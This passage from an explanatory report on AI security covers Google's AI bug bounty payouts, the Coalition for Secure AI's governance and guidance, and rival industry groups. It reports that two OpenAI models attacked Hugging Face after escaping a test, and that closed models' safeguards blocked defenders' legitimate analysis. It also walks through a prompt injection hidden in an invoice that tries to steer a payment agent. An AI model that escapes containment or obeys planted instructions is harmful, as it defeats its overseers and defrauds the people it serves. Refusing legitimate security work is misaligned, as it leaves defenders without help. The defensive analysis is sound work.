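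The forum post goes further and argues that all three companies should pay for almost any flaw that could cause substantial harm. It also objects to OpenAI's requirement that an attack work at least half the time, since a terrorist group would need only one success. This objection is a good one when a jailbreak is dangerous, because the attacker can keep trying. Dropping the requirement would make reports harder to check, though, since a panel might need hundreds of attempts to confirm an attack that works once in a hundred.

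### What Google has paid

When the separate programme opened, researchers had earned over $430,000 for AI flaws in the two years since 2023, according to Kotsovinos and Flynn. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* lists over $400,000 in rewards from a single invitation-only hacking event in Tokyo in April 2025, which produced more than 70 reports. If the two-year total includes Tokyo, all other AI reports earned only about $30,000.

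Later figures suggest that the total left out at least part of the event. Heise's *Google: $17.1 million paid out in bug bounty program 2025* reported that Google paid $890,000 for AI flaws in 2025, including $390,000 through the new programme. The remaining $500,000 is more than the supposed total for the previous two years. Payments outside the new programme after early October could explain some of the difference, since a hacking event in Mexico City that month also covered AI. TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* puts the new programme's share at $350,000, which makes the discrepancy larger. No totals have been published for later years.

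AI flaws accounted for about 5% of the $17.1 million Google paid across all its bounties in 2025. Chrome accounted for over $3.7 million and Google Cloud for over $3.5 million, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025*. These amounts also depend on how many people look for flaws and what Google offers them, so the smaller AI total doesn't show that AI products have fewer flaws.

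*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* notes that bounty programs have a poor reputation for paying researchers fairly, and calls for higher maximums for the most serious AI flaws. In early 2025 Google's general bounty offered up to $101,010 for remote code execution, which lets an attacker run their own programs on someone else's machine. This was five times the basic maximum for a rogue action. Some difference is reasonable, since a hijacked server can expose many users at once and a hidden instruction may affect only the person whose assistant reads it. But an attacker can send the same instruction to millions of people, which makes the smaller reward harder to justify.

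The AI programme pays at most $5,000 for model theft. That looks especially low given the effort Google DeepMind puts into guarding its weights, but the programme covers only thefts that involve interacting with the model. A researcher who found a way into the servers that hold the weights could probably claim a larger reward under the general security rules.

Average payments give the complaint less support. The Tokyo event paid roughly $5,700 per report, somewhat more than the $4,900 at a general event in Las Vegas that August. A June event on Google Cloud paid about $12,300 per report.

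## The Coalition for Secure AI: turning a company framework into shared guidance

Google's bounties mainly improve its own products, but Google wrote SAIF for other organisations too. A retailer may buy a model from one company, run it on another's cloud and connect it to a third's tools, so guidance on securing the model works best if all of these companies follow it. In *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations*, Adkins and Venables (2024) wrote that putting an industry framework into practice requires close collaboration and "above all a forum to make that happen". They cited Google's work on extending SLSA provenance records to AI models as something the forum could build on.

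Google and its partners announced the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) on 18 July 2024, after about a year of preparation. The other founding members were Amazon, Anthropic, Chainguard, Cisco, Cohere, GenLab, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, PayPal and Wiz. OASIS Open, a non-profit consortium that develops technical standards, hosts the coalition. CoSAI works only on security and excludes bias, misinformation and harmful content, much as Google's AI bounty does.

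Each sponsoring organisation has one vote on the governing board, according to CoSAI's *Mission and Scope*, so Google has no more votes than any other sponsor. The board controls the budget and strategy and approves official publications. A technical steering committee, which has seats for academic, non-profit and government members, directs the technical work and advises the board. David LaBianca of Google has co-chaired the board since the launch. In July 2026, CoSAI listed Omar Santos of Cisco as the other co-chair, and staff of IBM and Anthropic as co-chairs of the technical committee.

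### What the workstreams have published

CoSAI began with three workstreams and added a fourth, on agents, in June 2025.

| Workstream | Main publications | Main recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Software supply chain | Supply chain risks (June 2025), model signing (November 2025) | Sign models, then link the signatures to show where each model came from, then add structured records that policies can check |
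| Preparing defenders | Overview for defenders (July 2025), incident response (November 2025), shared responsibility (May 2026) | Adapt existing security frameworks, prepare for attacks specific to AI, and agree who is responsible for what |
| Risk governance | Risk map (September 2025, since revised) | Match each risk to controls and to the people who own them |
| Agents | Security of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI to tools (January 2026), identity and access (March 2026) | Give each agent its own identity and narrow, short-lived permissions |

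The incident response guide adds playbooks for attacks such as data poisoning and prompt injection, which ordinary response plans do not cover, according to OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025).

CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) addresses the division of duties between model makers and model users, which Google's risk map leaves unclear. It divides an AI system into five layers and, as CoSAI's *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong?* explains, gives each component exactly one responsible party. This makes it harder for each company to assume that the other has done the work. The single-party rule is harder to apply to prompt injection, since an attack may need both a model that follows malicious instructions and an application with overly broad permissions.

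The technical committee also published three principles for agents in July 2025. Agents should be "Human-governed and Accountable", "Bounded and Resilient", and "Transparent and Verifiable" (OASIS Open, *Coalition for Secure AI Marks First Anniversary with New Principles*, 2025). These principles closely resemble the three Google had published two months earlier.

### How to secure an invoice agent

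CoSAI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) gives practitioners a detailed example in which a company's agent reads suppliers' invoices, compares them with purchase orders and proposes payments. The agent can also make small payments by itself.

The company first registers the agent in its directory, recording its version and risk level. The agent receives short-lived credentials that let it read invoices and purchase orders and make payments within strict limits. When an employee in accounts payable starts a session, the agent also receives a token that names both the employee and the agent and lists what the agent may do for that employee.

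The payment system checks these permissions again before it pays. Under CoSAI's sample rule, the agent must have the invoice role and the employee must be an accounts payable analyst. The amount can be at most 5,000, the supplier must be on an approved list, and the risk score must be below 70. Larger payments need extra approval. The company logs every action. If payments to a new supplier suddenly rise, its security team can withdraw the agent's credentials or turn off automatic payments.

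Companies used most of these controls, such as spending limits, approved suppliers and audit logs, long before they had language models. The token relies on OAuth, an established standard for letting one application act for a user in another. CoSAI advises organisations to extend their existing access systems and avoid separate "agent-only" ones, which applies Google's 2023 argument to access control.

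The newer controls account for how agents differ from employees and ordinary programs. Conventional access systems often check a user only once per session, but an agent's behaviour can change within a session, so CoSAI recommends checking permissions at every step. For higher-risk agents, it also recommends tying the agent's identity to a signed record of its code and model, so that an attacker who swaps the model loses access. A company can also mark an agent as "tainted" once it has read sensitive data, and stop it from contacting outside services until someone clears it.

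Suppose an invoice contains a hidden instruction to pay 4,000 to an attacker's company. The payment fails because the company is not an approved supplier. But a dishonest approved supplier could hide an instruction to skip the purchase order check and pay 4,000 for goods nobody ordered. The sample rule would allow this unless the risk score caught it, because only the agent compares invoices with purchase orders. The buyer could prevent the fraud by making the payment system require a matching purchase order, which is another ordinary, deterministic control.

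CoSAI is less clear about what an agent's identity is. It recommends a "short-lived" identity in one passage and a "persistent" one in another. It probably means that the identity lasts while the credentials expire, but it should state this explicitly for engineers building the system.

### What CoSAI did with Google's risk map

Google's main contribution to CoSAI's guidance is the data behind the SAIF risk map. *A summer of security* (Walker, 2025) announced the donation in July 2025. OASIS Open's *Google Donates Secure AI Framework (SAIF) Data to Coalition for Secure AI* (2025) reports that the map was available as the CoSAI Risk Map by 16 September. The data consists of machine-readable lists of components, risks and controls, so a company can load them into its own compliance tools.

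In October 2025, CoSAI replaced the map's single box for agents and plugins with separate components such as reasoning, memory and external tools. Google published its own agent extension that month, so it is hard to tell how much of this change came from other members.

By June 2026, CoSAI had moved further from Google's design. It had replaced the two roles of model creator and model consumer with seven, including model provider and application developer. The new roles should help companies that fit neither of Google's roles well, such as one that buys a model and then fine-tunes it for others. One passage in the documentation still assigns controls only to creators and consumers, though. CoSAI also replaced Google's self-assessment questionnaire with a tool that shows people the risks and controls for their role, without giving them a score.

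CoSAI has also linked the map's entries to other frameworks, including one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). This could save a company from assessing the same risk twice under different names, but CoSAI's *Metadata mappings* describes the links as best-effort and not authoritative.

Other members have donated work too. In February 2026, Cisco contributed CodeGuard, a set of security rules and skills for AI coding agents (OASIS Open, *Cisco Donates Project CodeGuard to Coalition for Secure AI*, 2026).

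### Evidence of adoption

No published figures show how many organisations follow SAIF or CoSAI's guidance, or whether those organisations have fewer security incidents. The available evidence is indirect and fairly weak.

CoSAI grew from 14 founding members to 35 partners in late 2024, according to Google's *SAIF Risk Assessment*, and to more than 45 by July 2025. The latest available count, in CoSAI's *Addressing what's next in securing enterprise AI* from April 2026, was still more than 45, so growth seems to have slowed. Meta became a Premier Sponsor, the highest tier, in February 2026. Palo Alto Networks had been a Premier Sponsor in November 2025, but OASIS Open (2026) did not name it among them when Meta joined.

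Membership also shows only that companies support the project. CoSAI publishes its work on GitHub. By July 2026, 92 people had starred the repository containing the risk map, and it had 35 forks, or copies that people can modify. The agent workstream's repository had 120 stars. These numbers are small for guidance backed by the world's largest AI companies, though people can read it without starring it.

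For CoSAI's first anniversary, OASIS Open collected statements from 23 sponsors. Most praised the coalition's mission or their own part in it. Only one, the technology company VE3, clearly said the guidance had changed its internal practices, and it gave no figures.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *#BHUSA* (2024) that the field had neither a shared taxonomy nor empirical measurements, and so could not reliably tell a severe risk from a mild one. CoSAI now has a taxonomy in the risk map, but in July 2026 it said its contributors were still working to develop the scorecard Google had announced at the launch.

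### Guidance written by vendors

Many of CoSAI's sponsors sell AI models, cloud services or security products, and gain when customers decide they need more of them. CoSAI's *Join Us* lists the chance to "attract prospects" among the benefits of membership. Premier Sponsors pay $70,000 a year, while other companies pay between $2,600 and $31,500, depending on their size.

The identity paper shows how such interests could affect the advice. For high-risk agents, CoSAI recommends keeping cryptographic keys in secure hardware, and its examples include an Intel product. One of the paper's two editors was an Intel employee, and another Intel employee helps lead the workstream. The advice is hard to dismiss as advertising, because it is technically reasonable and the examples also include technology from AMD and Arm.

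CoSAI has several safeguards against capture by one vendor. Anyone can contribute without paying, most of the work takes place in public repositories, and meetings have a no-solicitation policy (CoSAI, 2024). The contributors to the identity paper also included staff of Google, Amazon, IBM, Cisco and Meta, who would have little reason to accept a text that favoured a rival.

These safeguards protect less well against interests that the vendors share. An outsider can object to a draft, but sponsors hold nearly all the votes on whether to approve it. OASIS Open is not fully separate from the sponsors, since its *Board of Directors* included staff of Anthropic, EY, Microsoft and NVIDIA in September 2025.

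A shared bias would most likely show in what the guidance leaves out. The identity paper sorts agents into four classes by capability and risk, and recommends controls for each. Even for the riskiest class, it recommends stronger controls and human approval, whereas the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has advised that some tasks may have to be done without a language model. An academic institution can join CoSAI's board for $1,300 a year, so critics could afford a seat, but they would need many allies to win a vote.

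### Overlapping groups

CoSAI says it exists because developers face a patchwork of inconsistent guidelines. Almost two years after its launch, it joined Multi-Organization Secure AI Coordination (MOSAIC), another group meant to address the same problem. MOSAIC began on 18 May 2026 with eight charter members: CoSAI, NIST, the Center for Internet Security, the Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute, the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning and two projects of OWASP, a software security organisation.

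The Center for Internet Security's *MOSAIC Coalition Launches to Operationalize AI Security Standards and Reduce Industry Fragmentation* (2026) describes the existing guidance as confusing and often conflicting. MOSAIC's members plan to agree on definitions, then align their guidance. CoSAI had evidently not ended the fragmentation, and each of its publications gave security teams more guidance to reconcile. MOSAIC may do better because its members wrote much of the competing guidance and can change it.

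The Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia launched on 27 July 2026 and the Linux Foundation hosts, has a more contested aim. Its *AI security has to be built in the open* argues that defenders need open models and tools that they can inspect, adapt and run on their own computers. The alliance had more than 120 members by 4 August, but Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had not joined, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Several CoSAI sponsors, including Nvidia, Cisco and IBM, are also members of the alliance.

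A recent attack on Hugging Face gave the Alliance a good example. SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026) reports that closed models' safeguards blocked Hugging Face from analysing the attack, so it used GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. OpenAI later disclosed that two of its own models had carried out the attack after escaping from a test.

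This shows that defenders need a capable model that will not refuse legitimate security work, but not that the model's weights must be public, since a closed provider could relax its safeguards for trusted defenders. Open weights also help attackers, who can remove a model's safeguards and keep using it whatever its developer later decides. Google DeepMind's rules for guarding its most capable models rest on the opposite judgement, that some weights are too dangerous to release. Both sides have commercial reasons for their views, because Google sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells chips to people who want to run open ones.

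The Alliance has also proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange, which would collect some of the evidence that CoSAI lacks. Organisations would confidentially report incidents and near misses involving AI agents. The Alliance would look for controls that fail repeatedly and base its recommendations on those failures. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed serious incidents of this kind in July 2026, so the exchange would lack important cases if they and Google did not take part.
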